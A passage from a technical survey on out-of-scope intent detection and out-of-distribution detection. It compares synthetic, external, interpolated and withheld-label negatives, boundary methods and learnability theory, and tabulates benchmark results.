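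A smaller generator was enough for far unknowns but slightly worse for near ones. When the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote the negatives for the toxicity task, the detector still rejected every maths problem. It accepted 13.6% of the film reviews and 18.8% of the ToxiGen statements, compared with 10.2% and 12.7% when the larger version wrote the negatives.

### What a stronger generator can improve

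Generated negatives can be badly written or cover the wrong categories. A rough comparison from Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests that poor writing lowered the average AUROC much more than wrong categories did. Supplying the true names of the hidden classes raised it by 1.2 points, from 79.4% to 80.6%. Then replacing GPT-J's examples of those classes with real ones raised it by another 7.4 points.

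The film-review results in Abbas and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. The prompt already asked for film reviews, so the gap between 10.16% and 0.055% must come from differences between generated reviews and real ones. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with the 70-billion-parameter version closed about a quarter of the gap to real data on the film reviews and over 40% of it on ToxiGen. Better models should narrow these gaps further, but they may not need to close them, because the real training examples came from the same datasets as the test inputs and shared their formatting and other quirks, which would not help a detector in use.

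Recent work tries to improve the generated text by giving the generator feedback. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a detector of off-topic questions for a JPMorgan chatbot that supports a cash management product. A generator model writes off-topic questions. A second language model receives a real customer question and a generated one, decides which is which and explains its choice. A further step rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the giveaways, and the cycle repeats until the changes stop helping. This resembles the GANs of 2019, except that the feedback is a written explanation instead of a numerical correction.

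Lakara and colleagues kept the second model's prompt fixed. When they let the prompt change too, the model gradually shifted from judging whether questions were real to judging whether they were harmful. The two judgements are easy to confuse in this setup because all the real questions were harmless and all the generated ones broke the rules.

The team trained Gemma 3, a language model with one billion parameters, on 250 real questions and 250 generated ones. They then tested it on 200 real questions that people had labelled, of which 46 were off-topic.

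| Detector | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no training | 0.44 | 77% |
| Gemma 3, negatives written in one pass | 0.45 | 73% |
| Gemma 3, negatives written with feedback | 0.66 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt | 0.45 | 72% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that accepts everything is right 77% of the time. The untrained model's scores imply that it did accept everything. The two measures together suggest that the model trained on one-pass negatives caught only about two of the 46 off-topic questions. The model trained on negatives generated with feedback caught about 22, but it also rejected about 24 of the 154 legitimate questions. The feedback evidently made the negatives more useful, although the test is small and more than half of the off-topic questions still got through.

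GPT-5.2 also caught only about two, which is surprisingly few given how well a language model can recognise CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. A language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, and a different prompt might have done better. "Off-topic" may also have had a narrow meaning for this product that was hard to describe.

Image researchers have adopted similar designs. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) follows the two stages of Novelty Prompting. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items, and an image generator paints them into photographs of roads. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector scores each generated image, and the score guides the next version towards the boundary of the known classes. The method aims to make images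 both plausible and novel by keeping the style and setting of known images while changing their main content.

### Guessing the categories

Better-written samples don't help a developer predict which categories users will bring. The small gain from true names in Xu and colleagues' tests may make this problem look easier than it is. With three known news topics and one hidden, a list of news genres soon includes something close to the missing one. A bank's 77 intents are much more specific, and the requests outside them depend on which products the bank sells, which ones customers wrongly believe it sells, and what it launches next year. A general-purpose model has no special information about any of this unless the developer includes it in the prompt.

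*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) explains that developers can't list every off-topic request by hand, and before launch they often have no real ones to collect. A language model is useful here because it produces a longer and more varied list than a person could, at little cost. But the list reflects the model's own probabilities, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unknowns a language model is unlikely to generate might still confuse a classifier trained on its output.

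Fluent writing can't make up for a missing category, even if the generator writes flawless examples of a hundred others. For example, a convincing request for a mortgage adds a negative near other mortgage requests, but not near requests to order a card for a child.

The choice of prompt also affects which categories a generator proposes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that when an image-and-text model was given known images and prompted to suggest unknown ones, its suggestions stayed close to the known images. This worked for near unknowns but not for far ones. For far unknowns, the method therefore starts from text prompts alone, generates images from the suggestions and uses these images to prompt for more. Abbas and colleagues left the known examples out of their prompts for far unknowns for a similar reason. The examples that make generated text plausible also narrow its range,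 so a bank that prompts a generator only with its customers' past requests should expect mostly near unknowns.

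## The view that no set of negatives can represent the unknown

Encyclopedia sentences, averaged vectors and generated requests each cover only some of what users might ask. Li and colleagues argue that better negatives won't solve this, because no training set can represent everything outside the known classes.

### The argument

Unknown inputs need not have anything in common except that they belong to no known class. A mortgage request, a question about pineapples and a string of typing errors may share no topic, form or words. Li and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where unfamiliar situations are sure to arise but differ each time.

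The features that reveal one kind of unknown may therefore be useless for another. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated known photographs from one set of unknown photographs, detection of two other unknown sets got worse. Training with negatives rewards a network only for learning features that separate the known classes from those negatives. They therefore conclude that an "anything else" class works only if its examples share a common structure and represent the unknown inputs the classifier encounters in use, which they consider unrealistic in many settings.

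The argument is strongest for systems with very varied inputs, but messages to a bank's assistant share some structure, since most are short requests about money. A detector also doesn't strictly need negatives that represent the unknown. In the one-dimensional example, a detector trained with negatives around 4 and −4 rejected an input at −6, although no negative lay near it. Negatives have to differ from the known data in the same ways as the unknowns do, but they don't have to resemble the unknowns otherwise.

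Li and colleagues also argue against detectors trained only on known data, and devote most of their paper to this. These detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, but neither measurement determines whether the input belongs to a known class. Modelling the density of known inputs, p(x), doesn't solve the problem, because the best score is u(x)/p(x), where u(x) is the density of the unknown inputs met in use. Known data provide no information about u(x). Training with negatives replaces u(x) with q(x), the density of the negatives.

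In the team's example, known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong model with a mean far below 0 ranks larger inputs as more unusual and reaches 92.1%, the best possible AUROC. If the unknown inputs were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would score 7.9%, while the perfect model would still score 85.5%. The best detector therefore depends on the unknown inputs, even when the developer knows everything about the known data.

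Li and colleagues recommend pre-training on many classes, which gives a network more features to work with, but they found substantial errors even in very large networks. They call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, though they do not propose one.

### What known examples alone can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the problem mathematically. In their setting, a learner receives known examples and picks a detector from a fixed set, such as all those a network of a given size can compute. A situation consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs and the share α of inputs that are unknown. Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest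 achievable error at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

They prove that learnability requires the following condition:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest error on known inputs + α · lowest error on unknown inputs

In other words, a single detector must do as well on known inputs as the best detector for those alone, and likewise on unknown inputs. No detector can do this when the two overlap. Take the earlier example, with known inputs centred on 0 and unknown ones centred on 4. Accepting everything makes no errors on known inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on unknown inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half the inputs are unknown, the best detector rejects everything above 2 and still misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. If only a tenth are unknown, the best cut-off moves to about 2.55, and we can't tell from the known examples which share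 applies.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unknown inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar condition for it, which requires one ranking to be best for every kind of unknown. Unknowns centred on 2 and on −2 need opposite rankings, so no ranking is best for both.

If any combination of known and unknown distributions may occur, detection of unknown inputs is not learnable with any set of detectors that can both accept and reject. Even if known and unknown inputs never overlap, it is generally not learnable with detectors of limited flexibility, which include most neural networks of a fixed size. For fully connected networks, it becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of limited length meet that condition, but there are too many possible messages for the guarantee to be useful.

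Detection can be learnable for narrower collections of distributions. Suppose only finitely many known distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

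Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that one rate hold for every situation. Under uniform learnability, a developer can state in advance how many examples will give a certain accuracy in any situation in the collection. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches that accuracy and stops, but the number of examples depends on the situation and may have no upper limit. This turns several negative results positive:

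| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a given distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
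| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The proof for the gap uses a detector that accepts an input if it lies within τ of any training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unknown, because every unknown is more than τ from every training example, and it accepts more of the known region as examples are added. But covering that region can take an enormous number of examples. With τ at 0.1, five well-placed examples cover a line of length 1, while a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs more than 5^10 (about 9.8 million). The developer also has to know τ in advance.

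If the known region is convex, the detector accepts the convex hull of the training examples. Every average of known examples then counts as known, but Zhan and colleagues train their classifier to reject such averages. The two rules can't both be right for the same feature space, and we can't tell from the known examples alone which one is.

Both sets of theorems show that some assumption about the unknowns is unavoidable, but neither covers training with negatives, so they don't prove that it fails. A developer who uses any kind of negative assumes that whatever separates the negatives from the known classes will also separate the unknowns encountered in use.

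The theorems are also worst-case results. They require a learner to succeed in every situation in the collection, while a bank faces only one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs.

### Why partial coverage can still help

Researchers who train with negatives can accept most of this and reply that some coverage is better than none. Suppose a detector catches half of all unknown requests, and training with negatives raises the rate to 90% for the 30% of unknown requests that resemble the negatives. If nothing else changes, the detector now catches 62% of all unknown requests. Xu and colleagues saw gains of this kind even from Wikipedia text, and Li and colleagues concede that outlier exposure usually helps.

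The reply holds only if nothing else changes. In the one-dimensional example, a detector trained with negatives only around 4 accepted an input at −6, which a simple rule based on distance from 0 would have rejected. Partial coverage can therefore do worse than none if training with negatives replaces a rule that already rejects unusual inputs. Using the trained detector together with the older rule is safer, because inputs unlike any negative still have to pass that rule.

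### Boundaries around the known classes

The spheres of Zhang, Xu and Lin, which did well in earlier comparisons, come from a boundary method that works as follows:

1. Train BERT to classify the known intents, then average the feature vectors of each intent to get its centre.
2. Give each intent a sphere around its centre, with a radius that training can adjust.
3. Increase the radius for each known example outside its sphere and decrease it for each one inside, until the two effects balance.
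4. In use, reject a request that lies outside every sphere, and otherwise assign it to the intent with the nearest centre.

The loss in the third step is the average absolute difference between the radius and the examples' distances from the centre. It is lowest when the radius equals the median distance, which would leave about half of each intent's training examples outside the sphere. A detector that rejects half of every known class can reach an average F1 of at most 67% on those classes, but Zhang, Xu and Lin report 77% to 89% on CLINC150. Their spheres must therefore have ended up wider than the radius that minimises the loss.

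A sphere also treats every direction alike. Zou and colleagues use ellipsoids, which accept a feature vector z for class k if

‖A_k(z − c_k)‖ ≤ Δ_k

Here c_k is the centre, Δ_k is the average distance of the class's examples from it, and A_k is a learned matrix that stretches or shrinks the boundary in different directions. Suppose the centre is (0, 0), Δ is 1, and A multiplies the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 2. The ellipsoid accepts (1.8, 0), which becomes (0.9, 0), and rejects (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1.2). A sphere with the same centre that accepts the first point also accepts the second.

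Using either shape assumes that no unknown request lies among the known examples of a class. *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) criticises this assumption and covers each class with several smaller spheres instead of a single large one. The smaller spheres can exclude gaps within a class, but they can't separate an unknown request from a known one if the network gives both nearly the same feature vector. Li and colleagues' objection to distance-based detectors therefore applies to boundaries of any shape.

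Boundary methods don't need negatives, although some researchers have added them. *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary* (2023) adjusts each sphere using examples of the other known classes as negatives. Zou and colleagues use blends of known examples to tighten their ellipsoids. They also tested spheres that need no negatives, setting each radius to enclose a fixed share of the class's training examples. The table gives macro-F1 on CLINC150.

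| Boundary | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres enclosing 97.5% of training examples | 83.20% | 85.05% | 87.04% |
| Spheres enclosing all training examples | 80.07% | 86.64% | 89.28% |
| Ellipsoids fitted with blends | 84.48% | 88.57% | 90.21% |

The better sphere in each column comes within two points of the ellipsoids. The large advantage of blends over the older boundary loss therefore overstates how much blends matter, since simple spheres also do far better than that loss. But a developer couldn't be sure of picking the better sphere, because the best share changed with the number of known intents and the team compared shares on test data that included unknowns.

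### Asking a language model directly

A developer can also list the intents in a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model to choose one or answer "none". This tests directly whether a message matches any intent, instead of inferring it from distance or confidence. It needs no negative samples, because the model has already learned what words like "mortgage" mean from a vast amount of text.

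Many models rarely choose "none". Zou and colleagues gave the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a list of 19 known banking intents and told it to answer with a special label if none applied. The test also included 58 unknown intents that were not on the list. Accuracy was 23.6%, about what a classifier would get if it labelled every known request correctly and never rejected anything. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 29.6%, while fine-tuning the model on the known requests gave 26.0%.

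The fine-tuned model did contain much of the information it needed. When Zou and colleagues fitted ellipsoids to its feature vectors instead of using its direct answers, accuracy was 83.7%. They attribute the poor direct answers to the lack of unknown examples in fine-tuning, where "none" was never the correct response.

Large models have this problem too. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports that language models which classify well when the correct label is on the list have trouble when it is missing. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested larger models on conversations between several people. In dialogues with a hospital's receptionist robot, where eight intents were known, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an F1 of 6.25% on out-of-scope requests. A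 BERT classifier trained on ten examples per intent, which rejected inputs on which five training runs disagreed, reached 40.70%.

They then used BERT to classify the requests on which it had high confidence and sent the rest to the language model with a shorter list containing only BERT's most probable intents. Compared with sending the full list, this raised F1 on out-of-scope requests in the hospital dialogues from 13.33% to 40.54% for Mixtral, another open model, and from 33.33% to 45.00% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. A shorter list leaves fewer wrong intents that seem to fit. But on television dialogue with 30 intents, shortening the list hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's score and slightly lowered Llama's.

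Smaller models also struggle to choose among the known intents. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models of up to nine billion parameters, giving them the full list of intents but no examples. Average accuracy was 46.8% on CLINC150 and 38.8% on Banking, and no model exceeded 80% on Banking. Stronger models can do much better, as Claude did on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, but a strong model doesn't guarantee good detection, since GPT-5.2 did poorly on the JPMorgan chatbot's questions.

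### Withholding the correct answer

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to answer "none" without any text from outside the known classes. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, do this by leaving the correct intent off the list:

1. Train a small classifier on the known intents, and take five example requests from each intent.
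2. Run the classifier on a request such as "someone stole my card", and put descriptions of its three most probable intents in a prompt. The target answer is the true intent, "lost card".
3. Put the same request in a second prompt, with three intents chosen at random from all the others, such as "exchange rate", "failed top-up" and "age limit". The target answer is "out of scope".
4. Fine-tune the language model on both prompts for every request, shuffling the order of the options in each pass.

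At inference, the system uses the small classifier's prediction if the classifier is confident. Otherwise, the language model receives the classifier's three most probable intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope".

The team tested the method on 6,492 real requests to a deployed dialogue system with 42 intents. When the language model handled every request, this fine-tuning raised its recall on out-of-scope requests from 40.3% to 69.8%, with precision almost unchanged at about 51%. Accuracy on the known intents rose from 76.8% to 85.6%, but on three public datasets it fell, by 0.2 points on one and by five to six points on the other two.

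*Beyond the Known* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model called UnLLM in a similar way. Each prompt lists a random subset of the known labels. The target is the text's true label if the subset includes it, and "unknown" otherwise. Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM outperformed earlier systems on six benchmarks.

These prompts are negative samples, because they are training examples that stand in for requests outside the list. Withholding is therefore a fourth way of making negatives, and it has some advantages over the other three. The text comes from real users, so the model can't recognise a negative by its style. The same sentence also appears with both answers, so the model has to compare the request with the options and can't learn that certain sentences are always unknown. A (K+1)-way classifier couldn't learn from such data, because it doesn't receive the list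 as an input and identical text would have contradictory labels.

Withholding also means the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. The developer assumes instead that comparing known requests with incomplete lists of intents teaches the model to compare new requests with the real list. This seems more plausible than expecting encyclopedia sentences to stand in for mortgage requests, particularly if the model already understands both the request and the intent descriptions. But it isn't guaranteed, because no training prompt contains a request from a truly unknown class.

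Zaera and colleagues choose the options in their training prompts at random, which makes these prompts easier than those in real use. Three random intents usually have little to do with the request or each other, whereas the small classifier's three best guesses tend to be similar. The language model could partly learn to answer "out of scope" whenever the options look unrelated, but this clue is missing in real use, where the options always come from the classifier. The gain in recall on real requests shows that the model learned more than this shortcut. Removing the correct intent from the classifier's own best guesses would create harder negatives, such as a stolen-card report offered only "blocked card" and "card not working". But the more closely the remaining options resemble the missing one, the more likely one of them is also correct.

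## Whether negatives should be close to the known classes or varied

Giving a language model intents that resemble the missing one is one way to choose harder negatives, but researchers disagree about how much harder negatives help. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend varied real data and don't require it to be close to the known classes. Hofmann and colleagues take the same approach to text, reasoning that data fully representing future unknown inputs are hard to find, so a large and varied corpus has to be used instead.

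Zhan and colleagues argue that a classifier needs both hard negatives near the known classes and easy ones far away. *BootOOD* (2025), a paper on images, uses no external data and makes its negatives from the known classes' feature vectors. It argues that even a carefully chosen external dataset may miss the fine distinctions that matter for recognising unknowns close to the known classes, and that making a classifier handle a wide variety of outliers can lower its accuracy on the known classes.

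### Four properties that change together

The debate runs together four properties of a set of negatives:

- Number is how many examples the set contains.
- Variety is how many different categories or kinds of input they cover.
- Closeness in style is how much they read or look like known inputs.
- Newness of category is whether they really belong outside the known classes.

A thousand mortgage requests in customers' own words fall outside the known classes and are close to them in style, but they all cover the same topic. Wikipedia sentences also fall outside the known classes and are more varied, though they are not close to them. A reworded report of a lost card is close but still belongs to a known class.

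Closer negatives move the detector's boundary towards the known inputs on the side where the negatives lie, but a boundary on the other side requires varied negatives. In the one-dimensional example, known inputs are centred on 0 and every group has a variance of 1. Negatives centred on 6 put the ideal detector's boundary at 3, while negatives centred on 2 put it at 1. If the unknown inputs are centred on 2, the boundary at 3 catches 16% of them and the boundary at 1 catches 84%. The closer boundary also rejects 16% of known inputs, compared with 0.1% for the other. Both detectors catch nearly all unknowns centred on 6 and almost none centred on −6.

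Both detectors also rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, 92.1% on the unknowns centred on 2. Placing negatives closer to the known classes can therefore greatly improve accuracy at a fixed boundary without changing AUROC.

### Number and variety

The number of negatives seems to matter least. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 of their 80 million web images worked almost as well as the full collection. *DROID* also gained little from more than a few hundred negatives of each kind. Small sets are sometimes unavoidable. Hofmann and colleagues mention that people who monitor machines by sound can record plenty of normal running but may have only a few outliers.

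To test variety, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from some CIFAR-100 classes as negatives. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), for which random scores would give about 17% in their tests. AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes of negatives, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. If they used all 500 training images of each class, the number of negatives also rose from 5,000 to 25,000, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of number.

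They also tried the reverse, using CIFAR-10 as the negatives for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and saw hardly any improvement. CIFAR-10 resembles CIFAR-100 in style and has 50,000 training images, which was nearly enough when the images came from the web, but these advantages did not make up for its having only ten categories.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* separates the two properties more cleanly. It trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with 1.28 million ImageNet pictures from 1,000 categories as negatives. Using a tenth of the pictures, still drawn from every category, changed the results little, but drawing that same number from only 100 categories made every method clearly worse. The test images were mostly far unknowns such as textures, house numbers and scenes, so this is strong evidence for variety only when the unknowns are far from the known classes.

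### External and interpolated negatives on CLINC150

Zhan and colleagues ran an ablation that removes one kind of negative at a time, and the results seem to favour negatives close to the known classes over varied ones. The table gives accuracy over K+1 classes, followed by F1 on the unknown class. The bottom row gives the same paper's results for an ordinary classifier with a threshold on its top probability.

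| Negatives | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.79 / – | 38.78 / – | 57.43 / – |
| External | 37.55 / 36.91 | 48.62 / 28.82 | 69.61 / 48.29 |
| Interpolated | 81.96 / 87.80 | 83.12 / 85.03 | 84.16 / 80.36 |
| Both | 88.44 / 92.35 | 88.33 / 90.30 | 88.08 / 86.28 |
| None, with a threshold | 66.60 / 73.20 | 68.61 / 57.78 | 73.41 / 57.83 |

With 25% of the intents known, external negatives alone raised accuracy by 18 points and interpolated ones alone raised it by 62. The benefits overlap, since external negatives added only 6 points when added to interpolated ones, and interpolated negatives added 51 when added to external ones. The same pattern holds in the other two settings, with smaller gains.

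These gains all look larger than they are because the starting point is a classifier without negatives, which has no way to reject a request. A simple threshold without negatives reached 66.60%, well above external negatives alone. The external text may have put the boundary too far out, as the negatives centred on 6 did, without making the classifier worse at ranking requests. If so, adjusting a threshold on the extra output would have recovered much of the loss. Zhan and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the ranking got worse.

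Besides being closer to the known classes than external negatives, interpolated negatives are averaged vectors instead of text, and training can make an unlimited number of them. Number is unlikely to explain why they help more, because the gain from external text stayed much smaller when Zhan and colleagues varied the number of each kind separately. Bai and colleagues' success with random noise suggests that negatives help by being near the known classes in feature space, on whichever side.

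### Changing the negatives under one loss

Xu and colleagues changed the negatives in smaller steps, keeping the contrastive loss and classifier the same. Each row below modifies the negatives from the row above. Without negatives, the AUROC is 71.1%.

| New negatives | Main change | Average AUROC | Gain | Range of gains over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | Any negatives at all | 74.1% | 3.0 | −1.1 to 5.3 |
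| Generated from an instruction | Subject and format | 74.6% | 0.5 | −1.0 to 3.8 |
| Generated with known examples in the prompt | Closeness in style | 77.9% | 3.3 | 1.7 to 5.5 |
| Generated with new category names | Newness of category | 79.4% | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Generated with the true names | The right category | 80.6% | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Real examples of the hidden classes | Everything still wrong with the generated text | 88.0% | 7.4 | 4.6 to 11.9 |

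(The four Wikipedia results average 73.7%, although the paper prints 74.1%. With the lower figure, the first gain is 2.6 points and the second 1.0.)

The larger gain from closeness in style than from newness may be misleading, because each gain also depends on how much the step changed that property. Xu and colleagues read 100 generated news items of each kind for each of the four hidden news topics. With new category names in the prompt, 41% of the items belonged to new classes, compared with 26% without them. Adding the names therefore changed only about one item in seven, yet AUROC on news rose by 2.1 points. The effect might be much larger with a generator that reliably wrote about the category it was given.

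The last row may include some of that effect, because real examples are all new and also have exactly the right style, and the experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

Generated negatives can also be close without being varied. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) tested this in text retrieval, where a system learns to rank the passage that answers a query above passages that only look relevant. Language models wrote the misleading passages. Their similarity to the queries and the correct passages clustered near the maximum, so some may have been correct answers themselves. Systems trained on them did worse than systems trained on misleading passages found by searching real documents, which covered a wider range. A larger generator didn't reliably help. Retrieval differs from recognising unknown categories because a negative there is wrong only for one query, but the result suggests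 that generated negatives shouldn't be judged by closeness alone.

### Nearer and farther sets of images

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared three sets of negatives for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The set farthest from CIFAR-100 contained photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 was nearer. They made the nearest set with a GAN trained to produce images that looked like CIFAR-100 but that six classifiers of the known classes disagreed about. They discarded images with very low disagreement, which probably showed a known class, and images with very high disagreement, which were too unlike the known data. In a version made for a larger photograph collection, the remaining images contain patches of real objects in an odd order and don't depict anything recognisable.

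They trained with outlier exposure and measured AUROC on unknown images from datasets not used as negatives:

| Negatives | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| House numbers | – | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | – | 83.1% |
| Generated near images | 87.0% | 81.7% | 84.4% |

The negatives nearest the known classes did best in every column, and the order was the same with a second network. They did best even on house numbers, which are far from the known classes, much as negatives centred on 2 also let a classifier detect unknowns centred on 6.

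Variety could explain part of this result. The generated images imitate 100 classes, while the house-number images and CIFAR-10 have ten each, and Mukhoti and colleagues did not vary closeness and variety separately. Their experiment shows that near negatives can beat two narrow sets, one of which is far from the known classes, but they didn't test near negatives against the large, varied collection of web images that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

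### Giving hard outliers more weight

Developers can also keep a varied set and focus training on its hardest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this by weighting outliers more heavily in the loss when they were difficult for the network. Detection of the hardest unknowns improved, but detection of noise and other images without realistic local detail got slightly worse. They concluded that close negatives are not enough to teach a detector to recognise different kinds of unknown. They give no figures, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

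The method in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, called diverseMix, combines variety with a preference for hard outliers. It averages pairs of external negatives to make new ones, whereas Zhan and colleagues average known examples. Its justification is an upper bound on a detector's error:

error in use ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + terms for network complexity and sample size + β

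The reducible error shrinks as training succeeds, and β depends on the lowest error any detector could reach. The variety of the negatives affects the shift error. Many detectors may fit the training data equally well. The shift error is the largest share of inputs encountered in use on which any one of them disagrees with the best detector for those inputs.

In the earlier example with negatives only around 4, a detector that rejects inputs above 2 fits as well as one that also rejects inputs below −4. If half the inputs in use are unknowns around −6, the two detectors disagree on almost half of all inputs. Adding negatives around −4 makes the first detector fit worse, so it no longer counts towards the shift error.

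The paper proves that adding new categories to a set of negatives can't increase this bound, provided that the negatives contain no known inputs and the network is flexible enough. This is limited evidence for variety over closeness because the theorem only compares a set with a larger set that contains it. It doesn't show whether Wikipedia text works better than a smaller set of banking requests. Adding negatives that are close to the known classes but come from a new category also counts as adding variety. Finally, lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error.

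To apply the theorem to blends, the paper assumes that a sufficiently even mixture of outliers from two categories belongs to neither. It then draws the mixing weights according to how much each outlier still looks like a known input. With S as the network's "known" score and T as a temperature that developers choose, the first outlier in a pair has an average share of

exp(S₁/T) / (exp(S₁/T) + exp(S₂/T))

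When diverseMix blends two outliers, it gives more weight to the one that looks more like a known input. On CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the share of unknown images wrongly accepted was 16.3% without mixing, 12.6% with ordinary random mixing and 8.5% with diverseMix. About half of the improvement thus came from the adaptive weights, although the paper attributes the gain to variety.

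Hardness alone doesn't seem to be enough. With T at 1, which tends to make the harder outlier dominate the blend, the error was 15.6%, almost as high as without mixing. Altering the outliers without changing their subject did not reliably help either. The error was 19.9% with added noise and 19.1% with parts of the image masked. For random colour changes, the paper reports 24.4% in one place and 14.5% in another.

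The paper also tested near and far unknowns separately, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data and negatives from 800 others. MixOE, an earlier method, blends outliers with known images. The figures are the share of unknown images wrongly accepted at the same threshold.

| Training | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| No negatives | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 59.1% | 55.0% |
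| MixOE | 68.4% | 50.5% |
| diverseMix | 59.8% | 48.6% |

Plain outlier exposure was slightly ahead on near unknowns, though the gap was about as large as the variation between runs, and diverseMix was clearly ahead on far ones. The paper suggests its blends may resemble far unknowns more than the original outliers do. MixOE's negatives are partly made of known images, yet they helped least with near unknowns, so moving negatives towards the known data doesn't always help. Accuracy on the known classes stayed between 85.5% and 86.4% for all four, so these results give little support to the concern in *BootOOD* that a wide variety of outliers lowers it.

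In the paper's film-review experiment, where all the unknown text came from other datasets, average AUROC was 65.1% without negatives, 91.6% with outlier exposure and 94.0% with diverseMix.

### How far the kind of unknown explains the disagreement

The results conflict much less when they are grouped by how close each test's unknown inputs were to the known classes. Wikipedia was varied enough as a source of negatives for the far unknowns in Hendrycks and colleagues' text experiments, while close negatives did much better on CLINC150, where most of the unknown queries were near the known classes. Closeness in style also helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the unknown classes came from the same datasets as the known ones.

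The ImageNet results fit this explanation. The negatives were external, but external negatives can be close to the known classes or far from them, and the 800 other ImageNet classes resemble the 200 known ones in style and often in subject. Outlier exposure with them cut errors on near unknowns by 11 points but didn't cut errors on far ones.

Karzanov and Detyniecki saw the same pattern with outliers placed just beyond each known class. Their method clearly led on near unknowns and was competitive but not the best on far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a method that only adjusts an already trained network detected textures better. They point out that the usual CIFAR benchmarks consist mainly of far unknowns, such as bedrooms and towers for a classifier of cats, cars and birds. A method that does well on those benchmarks may therefore do less well on near unknowns.

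However, Mukhoti and colleagues' near images also helped with far unknowns, and Zhan and colleagues gained 4 to 6 points by adding external text to interpolated negatives in a test dominated by near unknowns. A sensible default is therefore to use close negatives from as many categories as possible and add some varied external text. But these results don't show whether a developer limited to a few hundred negatives should prioritise closeness or variety.

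### An experiment that could settle the rest

An experiment would have to change the four properties independently and test near and far unknowns separately. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this in part. It takes negatives from the far group when testing on near unknowns, and from the near group when testing on far ones, so that no dataset is used for both negatives and testing. However, the near group is usually smaller, so the negatives differ in number as well as closeness. The protocol also never pairs near negatives with near unknowns, the case that matters most to the argument for close negatives.

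CLINC150 could supply all the pairings, because each of its ten domains has 15 intents:

1. In five domains, use eight intents as known classes, three as a source of near negatives and four as near unknowns for testing.
2. Take 15 intents from three other domains as a source of far negatives, and 20 from the last two domains as far unknowns.
3. From each source, make sets of 60 and 300 negatives, drawn from either three intents or 15. A set of 300 would have 100 requests from each of three intents, or 20 from each of 15.
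4. Make a second copy of each set in which a language model rewrites the requests as encyclopedia-style statements on the same subjects. This changes the style but keeps the category.
5. Make further copies of all these sets in which held-back requests from known intents replace half of the negatives, to measure the effect of newness.
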